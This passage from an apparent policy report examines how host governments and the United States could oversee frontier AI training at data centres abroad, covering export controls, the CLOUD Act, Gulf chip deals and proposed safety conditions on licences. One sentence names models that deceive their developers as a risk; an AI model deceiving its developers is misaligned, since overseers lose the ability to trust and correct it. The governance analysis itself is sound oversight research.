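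The order took legal effect at once. But China soon restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The most important was a plant in Guangdong that packaged chips made in Europe and had handled half of the company's worldwide volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands suspends Nexperia takeover order as China eases export curbs*. Honda and Volkswagen had to change their purchasing as supplies ran short.

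Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The government presented the suspension as the result of constructive talks with China. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thinks pressure from the car industry may have contributed. The court's measures stayed in force, so Zhang remained suspended. The supply chain did not recover at once. Evertiq's *Nexperia navigates China challenges, supply chain tested* (2025) reports Nexperia's warning that full recovery still depended on its own Chinese units.

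The Dutch government had authority over the headquarters, but production depended on a plant outside its authority. Similarly, a host government that took over an AI data centre would control the building and the machines, but the developer's engineers and the supply of new chips would remain abroad. The developer could withdraw its staff and remote support within hours, and its home government could refuse to license more chips.

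The comparison is limited because the Dutch order concerned Europe's chip supply, not AI safety. China could also retaliate easily because carmakers needed the chips within weeks, whereas a data centre can run for a long time without new deliveries. If the developer's home government shared the host's fears about a model, it might not retaliate.

### The obsolescing bargain

An older theory predicts that the host government's bargaining position should improve once a site is built. Raymond Vernon, an American economist, set it out in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), drawing largely on mines and oilfields. Before a foreign company invests, it can choose between countries, so a government that wants the project offers low taxes and few conditions. Once the company has dug a mine, it cannot move it, and the government can raise taxes, rewrite the contract or nationalise the operation. Vernon called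 this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms become out of date as soon as the company has invested.

The theory applies only if the investment is long-lived and hard to move, the foreign company owns it, and the host can run it without that company's continuing help. A copper mine can meet all these conditions, and governments nationalised many mines and oil companies in the 1960s and 1970s. The theory fits high-technology factories less well, because the host keeps needing the foreign company's newer designs.

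As of November 2026, Epoch AI counted no operating capacity at Stargate UAE, so the site is a less useful example than its planned size suggests. Epoch AI expected the first 200 MW, worth $7.6 billion, in December, and projects that the site will have cost $37.9 billion when it reaches full size in early 2028.

Most of that money will buy things that age quickly. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, computing equipment makes up about 80 per cent of the upfront cost of a data centre and lasts four years. Applied to Stargate UAE:

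$37.9 billion × 0.8 ≈ $30 billion of computing equipment

$30 billion ÷ 4 years ≈ $7.6 billion a year, or about $21 million a day

If the equipment loses value evenly, half of the $30 billion will be gone after two years. The buildings and power systems last much longer, but they account for only about a fifth of the cost. A government that seized Stargate UAE would therefore gain less lasting value than one that seized a copper mine, because the chips would soon be obsolete, while the ore would still be there decades later.

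Replacing the site's chips requires American approval. At full size, the site's 1,000 MW would power about 410,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, using the conversion Epoch AI applies to other sites. If the chips last four years, the site would need about 103,000 new ones a year to stay at that size. According to Epoch AI, the reported export agreements suggest a supply of 100,000 a year. Later chips will probably each use more power, so the site may need fewer of them. Even so, the Emirates could use most of their annual allowance to keep one site up to date, and the American government could let the site decline by withholding export licences.

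The site's ownership also fits Vernon's theory badly. G42, an Emirati company, probably owns the chips, so it could bear much of the $21 million lost each day in a shutdown, depending on its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI, the foreign developer, would have far less money tied up in the site than a mining company has in a mine.

### Dependence on host countries

Brookings reaches a different conclusion by considering many sites together. It argues that if a significant part of America's AI industry came to depend on facilities abroad, host states could gain "structural leverage" over American technological and economic decisions. They might use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and the United States would struggle to escape it because relocation is so expensive. Brookings compares this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it considers that degree of concentration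 unlikely for data centres.

The time needed to get power to a new site supports this argument. A developer that loses a gigawatt site may wait two years or more for another, even if it can buy the chips immediately. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026) also rates training as the least portable of three kinds of AI work.

A shutdown partway through a training run immediately hurts the developer, whose run may be worth billions of dollars, while a refused chip licence hurts the host gradually as its existing chips fall behind. The host therefore has its greatest leverage over a single run that lasts a few months, but the consequences for it last for years.

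The dependence Brookings worries about is mostly hypothetical for now. Most AI computing capacity is still in the United States, so an American developer with a site in the Gulf probably has others at home. Brookings does not estimate how much capacity would have to move abroad before hosts gained significant leverage, and its paper is an outline of future research. A host government could also use that leverage just as well in a dispute over tariffs or arms sales as in one over a dangerous model.

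### Whether a developer would believe the threat

A host's threat to stop a training run influences the developer only if the developer expects the host to carry it out. The host's losses would be heavy. It could lose rent, future projects and its place in the queue for chips, and other companies would wonder whether their own runs might be interrupted. Everyone would benefit from stopping a dangerous model, but a host such as the Emirates, with little more than a thousandth of the world's population, would bear most of the losses. If the developer could finish the run elsewhere, the host might take those losses and only delay the model.

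No host government is publicly known to have stopped a training run for the sake of AI safety. The June 2026 order against Anthropic came from the company's home government, applied to finished models and was based on fears of foreign military use. Texas can order power cuts to data centres, but it does so to protect the grid. Developers therefore have no precedent that would make them take the threat of a shutdown seriously. The lack of cases doesn't prove that governments would never act, since no evaluator is publicly known to have told a host that a run on its soil was too dangerous to continue.

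Smaller threats are easier to believe. The original agreement could let the host pause a run for a few days while evaluators test a checkpoint. Texas has a similar arrangement, in which some data centres must accept 30-minute shutdowns in return for a faster grid connection. At Stargate UAE's projected size, a three-day pause would waste about $63 million of equipment life, less than 0.2 per cent of the cost of the site. A developer might accept that in advance, and the host would have less reason to fear retaliation because the pause would not breach the contract.

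## How the United States supervises data centres abroad

The United States can supervise a data centre in another country without owning it or sending anyone inside. If an American company operates the machines, the US government can give that company orders at home. If the chips are American designs, as they nearly always are, it can set terms for their sale and, since November 2026, for who may rent them afterwards. A host government that wanted to inspect or pause a training run would therefore often find that American rules already applied at the site. Those rules mostly cover who uses the chips and include little about what the chips produce.

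### Orders to American operators

American authority over operators rests on their nationality, and a study of 775 foreign data-centre projects by Richardson and colleagues shows roughly how far it extends. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute" projects. They found projects in 123 countries, read the articles and announcements themselves, and recorded 26 facts about each project. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or sold cloud services from it. In place of missing chip counts, they used reported investment, which totalled $360 billion.

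| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including those inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other domestic companies | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The gap between 18 and 48 per cent means that American companies run relatively few projects abroad, but mostly large ones. Their true share of value could be higher, since they accounted for about 75 per cent of the value where the operator could be identified. The study also puts the share under foreign operators at about 53 per cent, but that figure seems to include Chinese companies' data centres in China, and is about 49 per cent without them.

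The method has weaknesses. Searching for "sovereign compute" probably favours projects that governments have promoted over ordinary commercial ones. The starting list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to companies that run their own machines. The researchers checked each case by hand, but an order to Equinix would give less direct control over the chips than an order to Microsoft. The data also predate the large Gulf projects, and Richardson and colleagues did not update them for the version they presented in 2026.

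Richardson and colleagues combine their result with Synergy's estimate that 54 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

On this estimate, the American government has a legal claim over about 76 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, because the data centres are either in the United States or run by American operators. The estimate may be too high, since Chinese data centres are hard to count and rarely have American operators.

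The figures for AI clusters give a similar total with a different breakdown. If 75 per cent of AI computing capacity is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China, 10 per cent is elsewhere. American companies operating 56 per cent of that remainder would add less than 6 percentage points to the share within Washington's reach. The customs-based estimate leaves 18 per cent for the rest of the world, and the same calculation adds about 10 points. American operators therefore add relatively little to the American share of the world total, although they matter a great deal to the countries that host them.

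Few host countries can use competition between the United States and China as leverage. In 26 countries, the only operators with identifiable investment were American, and in eight they were Chinese. Only five countries, including Norway and Saudi Arabia, had both.

### The CLOUD Act as a precedent

The closest legal precedent for giving an operator orders about machines abroad is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that the warrant did not cover data in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider under American jurisdiction must now hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores the data.

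The Act could already apply to a training run. A developer that rents machines from an American cloud company may store its checkpoints with the same company, and a court could probably order that company to hand them over in a criminal investigation. But investigators would need to suspect a crime, and training a dangerous model is not in itself a federal crime. The Act also gives the government no power to stop a computation, require notice of a training run or make a developer accept tests. Congress could grant these powers in a law based on the same principle, but it has not done so.

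Orders under the Act can conflict with the law of the host country, so an American company with servers there may have to break one law to obey the other. Under the EU's data-protection regulation, a company can hand over personal data on a foreign court's order only if an international agreement supports the order or the company has another legal ground for the transfer. China's Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

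The CLOUD Act gives companies some relief when American orders conflict with foreign law. Britain and Australia have signed agreements with the United States that let each side's investigators send orders directly to the other side's companies. A company can also ask an American judge to cancel or narrow an order if obeying it would break the law of a country with such an agreement and the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States. In other cases, the judge weighs both countries' interests under general legal principles and may still require the company to comply.

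Location can matter a great deal when the company is not American, as an older dispute over bank records shows. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained records of international bank transfers from SWIFT, a Belgian company, by serving subpoenas on its computer centre in Virginia. European authorities objected when this became public in 2006. SWIFT opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped storing European traffic in Virginia, so the Treasury needed Europe's agreement to continue. The European Parliament rejected the first proposed agreement in February 2010 and accepted one with more safeguards that July. The move had given European governments a veto over the Treasury's access to the data. A government hosting an American company's data centre would gain much less from its location, because American courts would still have jurisdiction over the company.

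If Washington orders an American operator to stop a training run in a country that wants it to continue, the operator can usually obey without breaking local law, since few laws oblige a company to train a model. The host would have to take control of the operator, as the Dutch government did with Nexperia, to keep the machines working. If Washington instead demands a copy of a checkpoint and the host forbids its export, the operator cannot obey both. American courts can act against its executives and most of its assets, while local police can act against its technicians at the site. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to settle such claims with host governments through diplomacy.

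### How American law follows a chip

US authority over chips reaches more data centres abroad than US authority over operators does. Richardson and colleagues found at least some American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify, including at sites with no American operator.

Most of these chips never enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, other companies build them into servers, and a distributor may ship the servers straight to Abu Dhabi. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to items made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools, and chip designers use American software. A Taiwanese company selling to an Emirati one may therefore need a licence from BIS, the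 export-control bureau.

These rules cover three kinds of event for any item subject to them. An export takes the item out of the United States, a "reexport" moves it from one foreign country to another, and an "in-country transfer" changes its user or use without taking it across a border. In-country transfers matter for data centres because the machines stay in place while the customers change.

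BIS decides whether an event needs a licence mainly by the item, the destination and the people involved. It sorts destinations into country groups. Group D:5 consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. Other groups cover countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology.

Since November 2023, BIS has also considered where a buyer is headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence for advanced chips as if it were in China. BIS later moved this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme, exporters asked whether the headquarters requirement still applied. A year later, BIS confirmed that it did in its *Guidance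 Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had itself created a gap in US export controls. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. A Chinese developer that could not buy 10,000 chips for its own site in Malaysia could therefore rent the same number from a Malaysian company there.

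### Licence conditions and approved data centres

When a sale needs a licence, BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on certain chip sales to China sets several conditions. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half the number of a given chip that it sells for use in the United States. It must also show that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from American ones. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent barred parties from using the chips remotely. Only the screening requirement concerns what happens at the data centre, and it doesn't cover the models that permitted customers train.

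Under the validated end-user programme, BIS examines a buyer in advance, and exporters can then ship it approved items without a separate licence each time. Otherwise, a company that builds many sites would need many licences. In *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), BIS opened the programme to data centres and promised to judge applicants by "detailed and verifiable criteria". Applicants give information about their security and customers, and agree to let American officials visit.

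The AI Diffusion Rule would have divided approved data-centre companies into two kinds. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, companies from the United States and certain allied and partner countries could have obtained "universal" status, a single authorisation to build almost anywhere. Companies from most other countries could have applied for "national" status, which would have covered specified locations.

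The programme fits safety oversight better than individual licences do. With a licence for one shipment, BIS has most of its influence before delivery, whereas an approved company has a valuable status that it can lose at any time. BIS could in principle ask such a company for regular reports on training runs, just as it asks about security.

### Checks on another country's soil

BIS uses end-use checks to verify what buyers tell it. An officer may visit a buyer before BIS grants a licence, or after delivery to see whether the goods arrived and who is using them. A small group of export control officers at American embassies and consulates does much of this work. At a data centre, an officer could compare serial numbers with shipping records and ask to see customer contracts.

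US export control officers have no police powers in the countries they visit, so each check depends on the host country's consent. Some governments let the company decide whether to allow the check. China's Commerce Ministry arranges the visits itself, and for long periods it arranged very few.

In October 2022 Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, said that if a government blocked checks on a company for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List, which makes shipments to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology. By December, China had allowed enough visits for BIS to take about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List. Russia had not allowed enough visits, and BIS moved several Russian companies to the Entity List.

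China probably gave way because its companies still had supplies to lose, while Russia was already under heavy sanctions. By that reasoning, a Gulf host should be even easier to persuade, because turning away an American officer would put its supply of replacement chips at risk. The host's right to refuse inspectors is therefore weaker against the country that controls the chips.

### The rule of November 2026

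On 19 November 2026, BIS closed much of the rental gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. BIS (2026) said when it released the rule that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for an export-control rule. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), uses "Super Intelligence" for artificial intelligence throughout, in line with a presidential order.

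Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives "a significant volume of computing power" to a company headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau, or to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. BIS will decide each application on its merits, and it expects data centres to find out who owns or controls their customers.

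Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Buildings count together if they are "linked", meaning they share resources and balance work over a network as one system, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's computing across them. Chips still count after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign product, however small a part of the product they are.

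The rule also applies after the sale, which extends American authority over the chips to their whole working life. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the limit, the owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's assertions about these earlier arrangements as contestable. BIS itself had treated cloud services as outside its rules. But an operator that needs new chips to replace its old ones may not want to challenge those assertions in court.

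BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or a social network shows each user, because it does not think they pose the same threat. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, four of them in South-East Asia, but exempts American companies that file reports. A separate July 2026 rule deals with the United Arab Emirates.

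Host governments have a reason to help with enforcement. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that Washington will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures such as import restrictions and new licence requirements.

### The end of the control on model weights

The November rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the only American export control written specifically for model weights. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had added this control for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private, and set the threshold at 10^26 training operations.

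That control included a version of the foreign direct product rule, which covered certain weights trained abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. Under that rule, a developer could not have relied on the argument that weights computed in Abu Dhabi fall outside American export rules. Without the control, BIS has much clearer authority over the chips at a Gulf site than over the models trained on them. A developer that finishes a run there and copies the weights to a third country no longer has to consider a licence requirement for weights, though general restrictions on military use and particular buyers may still apply.

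### How small the threshold is

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At the 16-bit speed used above for the Gulf approvals, each of the newer GB300 chips has a TPP of about 40,000. The limit is then about 300 chips, or a little over four racks, and it is lower if BIS counts the chip's faster 4-bit arithmetic. The 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 have more than 100 times the TPP that the limit allows.

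A cluster at the threshold would be far too slow for a frontier run. Dividing the limit by 16 bits gives its peak speed, and the usual 40 per cent utilisation gives its working speed:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 330 million seconds ≈ 10.6 years

With 8-bit arithmetic, the run would still take more than five years. Even a run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU threshold, would take about a year in 16-bit arithmetic.

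BIS seems to have aimed to cover more than frontier training. Its text refers to computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and 760 H100s are plenty to run one, adapt an existing model or do research. A low limit also makes evasion harder. A company that rented 700 H100s at each of a dozen sites would have useful capacity for serving customers, but it could not easily combine them into one training run without linking the sites and so exceeding the limit.

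The low limit makes the rule hard to enforce from a distance. At about a kilowatt per chip, 760 H100s draw less than 1 MW, far below the roughly 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect. The chips may also be inside a large, legal data centre. BIS will have to rely on operators' customer records, ownership searches and informants, because an end-use check that only counts chips will not reveal who uses them remotely.

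SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS released the text.

### Why this is not yet safety oversight

BIS justifies the rule by citing dangers that safety researchers also worry about, such as AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. But the rule uses the location of a company's headquarters to decide whose computing might create those dangers. This test is reasonable if the fear is that a rival army will use the model, but it works badly for accidents, models that deceive their developers, and criminals who misuse a model trained by a friendly company.

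Suppose an American developer trained a model in Abu Dhabi that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The chips would be licensed, the operator would have screened its customer correctly, and an end-use check would find every rack in place. The November rule would not require anyone to test the model. However, a Chinese company would need a licence to rent 800 H100s at the same site, even to train a harmless translation system.

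The rule may still reduce risk indirectly. If fewer companies can train frontier models, the rest may feel less pressure to rush, and governments have fewer developers to watch. But the rule could also increase risk. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training in China and using data centres abroad only for inference. Training runs would then move from Malaysia, where a host government or an American officer might at least see the customer's name, to China, which rarely lets foreign inspectors in.

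### What a safety condition would need

BIS could attach safety duties to chip licences without creating a new kind of regulation, because the November rule already contains most of the necessary provisions. The right-hand column below outlines how each provision might change.

| Part of the rule | As it stands | With a safety duty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Capacity rented to a company from a D:5 country or Macau | A training run above a compute threshold, whoever the developer is |
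| What the operator must find out | Who owns the customer | How large the planned run is |
| Changes after the sale | A new customer can create the need for a licence | A switch from inference to large-scale training can do so |
| Exempt work | Commercial recommender systems | Inference and small training runs |
| Main penalty | Loss of future chips | Loss of future chips |

An operator that relies on the current exemption for recommender systems already has to know, or at least ask, whether a customer is running a recommender system or training a language model. A safety rule would require the same kind of knowledge, which sensors or logs could help to check.

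The trigger could be much higher than the present one. A developer needs about 250 million TPP, or 16,000 H100s, to complete 10^26 FLOP in six months using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation, which is roughly 20 times the November threshold. A safety condition set at this level would affect only a few customers worldwide, though BIS would have to lower it for developers that train in 8-bit arithmetic.

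The duties could follow the four acts of oversight. The developer would tell BIS before starting a large run, let evaluators test checkpoints, protect the weights and accept a short pause if a test went badly. The licence holder is often the exporter or the operator, so it would have to pass these duties on to the developer by contract. BIS has few people who can evaluate a model, but the Commerce Department has a testing team in its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

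BIS would also need legal authority to impose safety conditions. Its governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is about national security and foreign policy. A condition requiring tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons would fit those purposes fairly well, but a general duty to train models responsibly might not. The statute exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, so a company would find even a legally doubtful condition hard to challenge. This exemption makes safety conditions easier to impose but leaves little protection against badly designed ones.

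### Objections to using chip licences

Conditions on chip export licences would not cover most frontier training. Export law applies when chips leave the United States, or when they move or change use abroad, and about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. A condition that required months of tests for a company's training run in Abu Dhabi would not apply to the same company's run in Texas. For American developers, a domestic law covering every run, wherever it took place, would be simpler and more complete. Licence conditions are more useful for foreign developers that train on American chips outside the United States, because the US government may have no other authority over them. They could also be a stopgap while there is no federal law on training.

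According to Morrison Foerster, US allies and companies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, before the Trump administration abandoned it. Governments that accept American rules against reselling chips to China may not accept American rules on how their own companies build models. They would also suspect, with some reason, that mandatory safety tests might reveal commercial secrets to the US government.

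Stricter terms also give buyers a reason to look for other suppliers. Richardson and colleagues warn that export controls work only while the United States dominates key parts of the chip supply chain, and that they conflict with the aim of selling American products. The danger is limited for now, since Chinese chips are slower and China needs most of them itself. But each new condition makes Chinese chips slightly more attractive, and a site that used them could fall outside American supervision altogether. Richardson and colleagues therefore think authority over operators may become more important with time, because it doesn't depend on where the chips come from.

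The rules are also unstable. The US government issued a worldwide licensing scheme, abandoned it and adopted the November rule within two years. It could likewise impose a safety duty and withdraw it within the life of a single site. It could also give up the duty in exchange for other concessions, since it negotiates over chip licences along with tariffs and investment.

A host government could make such a duty more durable by writing the same terms into its own permit or its contract with the operator. Both governments could then hold the developer to those terms, and the host's would still apply if US policy changed. The host would also have a reason to admit inspectors, because they would be checking compliance with its own rules as well as American ones.

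## The Gulf agreements and who controls what under them

The Emirati and Saudi governments could write safety terms into a contract more easily than most hosts, because they control the companies building the sites. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, whose chairman is Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman. Yet the published parts of their deals with American companies and officials mostly concern keeping chips away from China, and none of them requires a developer to announce a training run or let anyone test the model.

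### Four deals compared

Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, compared four Gulf deals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, using only public sources.

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. G42 owns the data centres that the deal covers, and Microsoft runs its Azure cloud on chips inside them. The cloud's customers include Emirati companies and public bodies.

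G42 is also paying for Stargate UAE, and its data-centre subsidiary Khazna is probably building it. Chavez expected G42 to run the facilities and OpenAI, Oracle and other American firms to run the AI systems.

The Saudi deals date from May 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Humain said they would together invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone". AWS would run the cloud there, and Humain would build language models on it. The companies did not disclose who would own the buildings.

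Humain's agreement with Nvidia gives an American company a much smaller role. Nvidia supplies the chips and software, and Humain owns and runs the data centres. Nvidia was to deliver 18,000 GB300 chips first, towards a planned 500 MW of capacity. At Abilene's ratio of about 2 kilowatts per chip, they would use only 36 MW, so most of the 500 MW is a goal rather than an order.

Chavez wrote a month before the US government approved the sale of 35,000 chips to each of G42 and Humain. The table updates the comparison to December 2026. Neither host government has published its inspection rights, so the last column shows what each government could rely on.

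| Deal | Owns the building | Runs the machines | Uses them | Likely basis for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 | G42 | Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud customers | Emirates: territory and control of G42. US: authority over Microsoft, and conditions on earlier licences |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle (expected) | OpenAI | Emirates: territory and control of G42. US: authority over OpenAI and Oracle |
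| AWS–Humain | Not disclosed | AWS | Humain and probably other AWS customers | Saudi Arabia: territory and control of Humain. US: authority over Amazon, and licence conditions |
| Nvidia–Humain | Humain | Humain | Humain, Saudi government and industry | Saudi Arabia: territory and control of Humain. US: licence conditions |

Owning a data centre does not necessarily give a host access to the models inside it. Microsoft has considered keeping the chips and model weights in a physically and digitally separate area, which it calls a "vault-within-a-vault". Under that design, G42 could own the data centre and supply its power, but its staff could not access the model.

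Saudi Arabia would have the most control over the Nvidia–Humain sites, because no American company would operate them. Officials could ask Humain for its logs or tell it to pause a training run. But they would have little independence as regulators, because the state owns Humain, the crown prince chairs it, and the models would probably be the state's own.

### The Microsoft–G42 assurance agreement

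Microsoft's investment came with a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the contract is between two companies. The American and Emirati governments advised on the text, which neither company has released. Microsoft (2025) says the agreement covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and customer checks.

According to Chavez, Microsoft's agreement with G42 requires G42 to screen its customers and exclude Chinese ones. A joint compliance committee is meant to meet every quarter to review risks and check that both companies are keeping their promises. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it doesn't have to rely on Emirati courts.

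This arrangement suits a commercial dispute or a diverted shipment of chips, but it would work poorly against a dangerous training run. A 33-day run could begin and end between two committee meetings, and arbitration often takes more than a year. Because the contract is between the companies, a government worried about a model would probably have to persuade one of them to act. Microsoft is more likely to act than G42, but it would be penalising a company it partly owns.

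The agreement also appears to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres, not G42's other projects. Chavez found no equivalent agreement for Stargate UAE or either Saudi deal.

G42 made further concessions on its own. It removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, sold its stakes in Chinese technology firms, and began checking business partners against American sanctions lists. These steps addressed Washington's main worry, which was who might get access to the technology.

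### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

G42 has built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment for its own chips. G42 describes it as a secure computing system with restricted access, staff screening, continuous logging and barriers that separate controlled chips from other equipment. Its rules draw on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that American federal agencies use. G42 developed the system under the guidance of both governments, and it was operating by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

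In February 2026 G42 announced an addition called a "common operating picture", which would continuously verify where each American chip was, who controlled it and whether its use was authorised. G42 also plans to use cryptography to track its clusters' work down to individual tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional hearing that American policymakers could have "total transparency" over G42's clusters. Combs (2026), in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, reports that Helberg also described the scheme as voluntary.

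Helberg described the system as further along than it was. A month later, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to a State Department account of a meeting with Emirati officials (reproduced in UAE Preferred, 2026). The Emirati embassy in Washington now calls it a pilot (UAE Embassy, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*).

If the system works as G42 intends, it could do much of what a safety regulator needs. A record of every job on a cluster would show when a customer began a large run and how much computation it had used. Officials could set an alert at 10^26 FLOP with little extra equipment. But the system's stated purpose is only to show that no unauthorised party is using the chips. Used only for that purpose, it would not flag a run by OpenAI, which is an authorised user, whatever the model could do.

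It is also unclear what the Emirati government would see. The embassy says the system gives "US partners" a view of the chips, and G42 mentions channels for "relevant regulatory authorities" without naming them. Sheikh Tahnoon could presumably ask for the same data as head of the company's controlling interest, but no published rule provides for this.

### From a framework to a licence-free list

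The American terms for the Emirates changed several times in fourteen months. In May 2025 the two governments announced a partnership that included a 5,000 MW campus in Abu Dhabi, of which Stargate UAE is the first 1,000 MW. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, and the campus's computing capacity was for big American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. The governments promised to tighten checks on customers and, according to the department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, to form a working group within 30 days. The group held its first interagency meeting in March 2026, ten months after the announcement.

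Chavez reports that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. American companies would receive 400,000 of them and G42 the rest. The licences would probably ban Chinese technology and staff, require logs that auditors could check, and give the United States a right to inspect.

Washington approved American buyers first. In October 2025 it cleared chips for companies such as Oracle to use in the Emirates but left out G42, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. It approved G42 and Humain in November. The Commerce Department said BIS was still working out the security and reporting requirements with both companies and would monitor compliance. BIS has not published those requirements.

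Then, on 10 July 2026, BIS dropped the licence requirement for a list of buyers in the Emirates. The rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, moved the country out of two groups that raise concerns about chemical, biological and missile technology. It joined the group that contains close American allies. For advanced chips, however, the Emirates have a special arrangement. Sellers still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on the approved list, which consists of:

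- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

Other companies can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. BIS also says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company. The rule doesn't limit how many chips the listed buyers may receive.

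G42 and Core42 must apply to stay on the list if they do not become US companies by 6 April 2027. A note to the list is stricter, ending their approval automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives the deadline as 10 April, but the date in the rule is 6 April in both places.

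### The case for the change and the case against it

BIS gives mainly military and commercial reasons for the July rule. The United States designated the Emirates a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and the Emirates supported Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the Emirates' position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. The reason most relevant to oversight is that the Emirates have built their own export control system and work with a BIS officer stationed in the country.

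Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) argues that Washington gave away its control over the chips and got little back. The Commerce Department had imposed security conditions through export licences, so a buyer that no longer needs a licence doesn't have to accept them. The article warns that Chinese companies might rent the chips remotely and that spies might find it easier to steal model weights. It also says the Emirates appear to have made no new security commitments.

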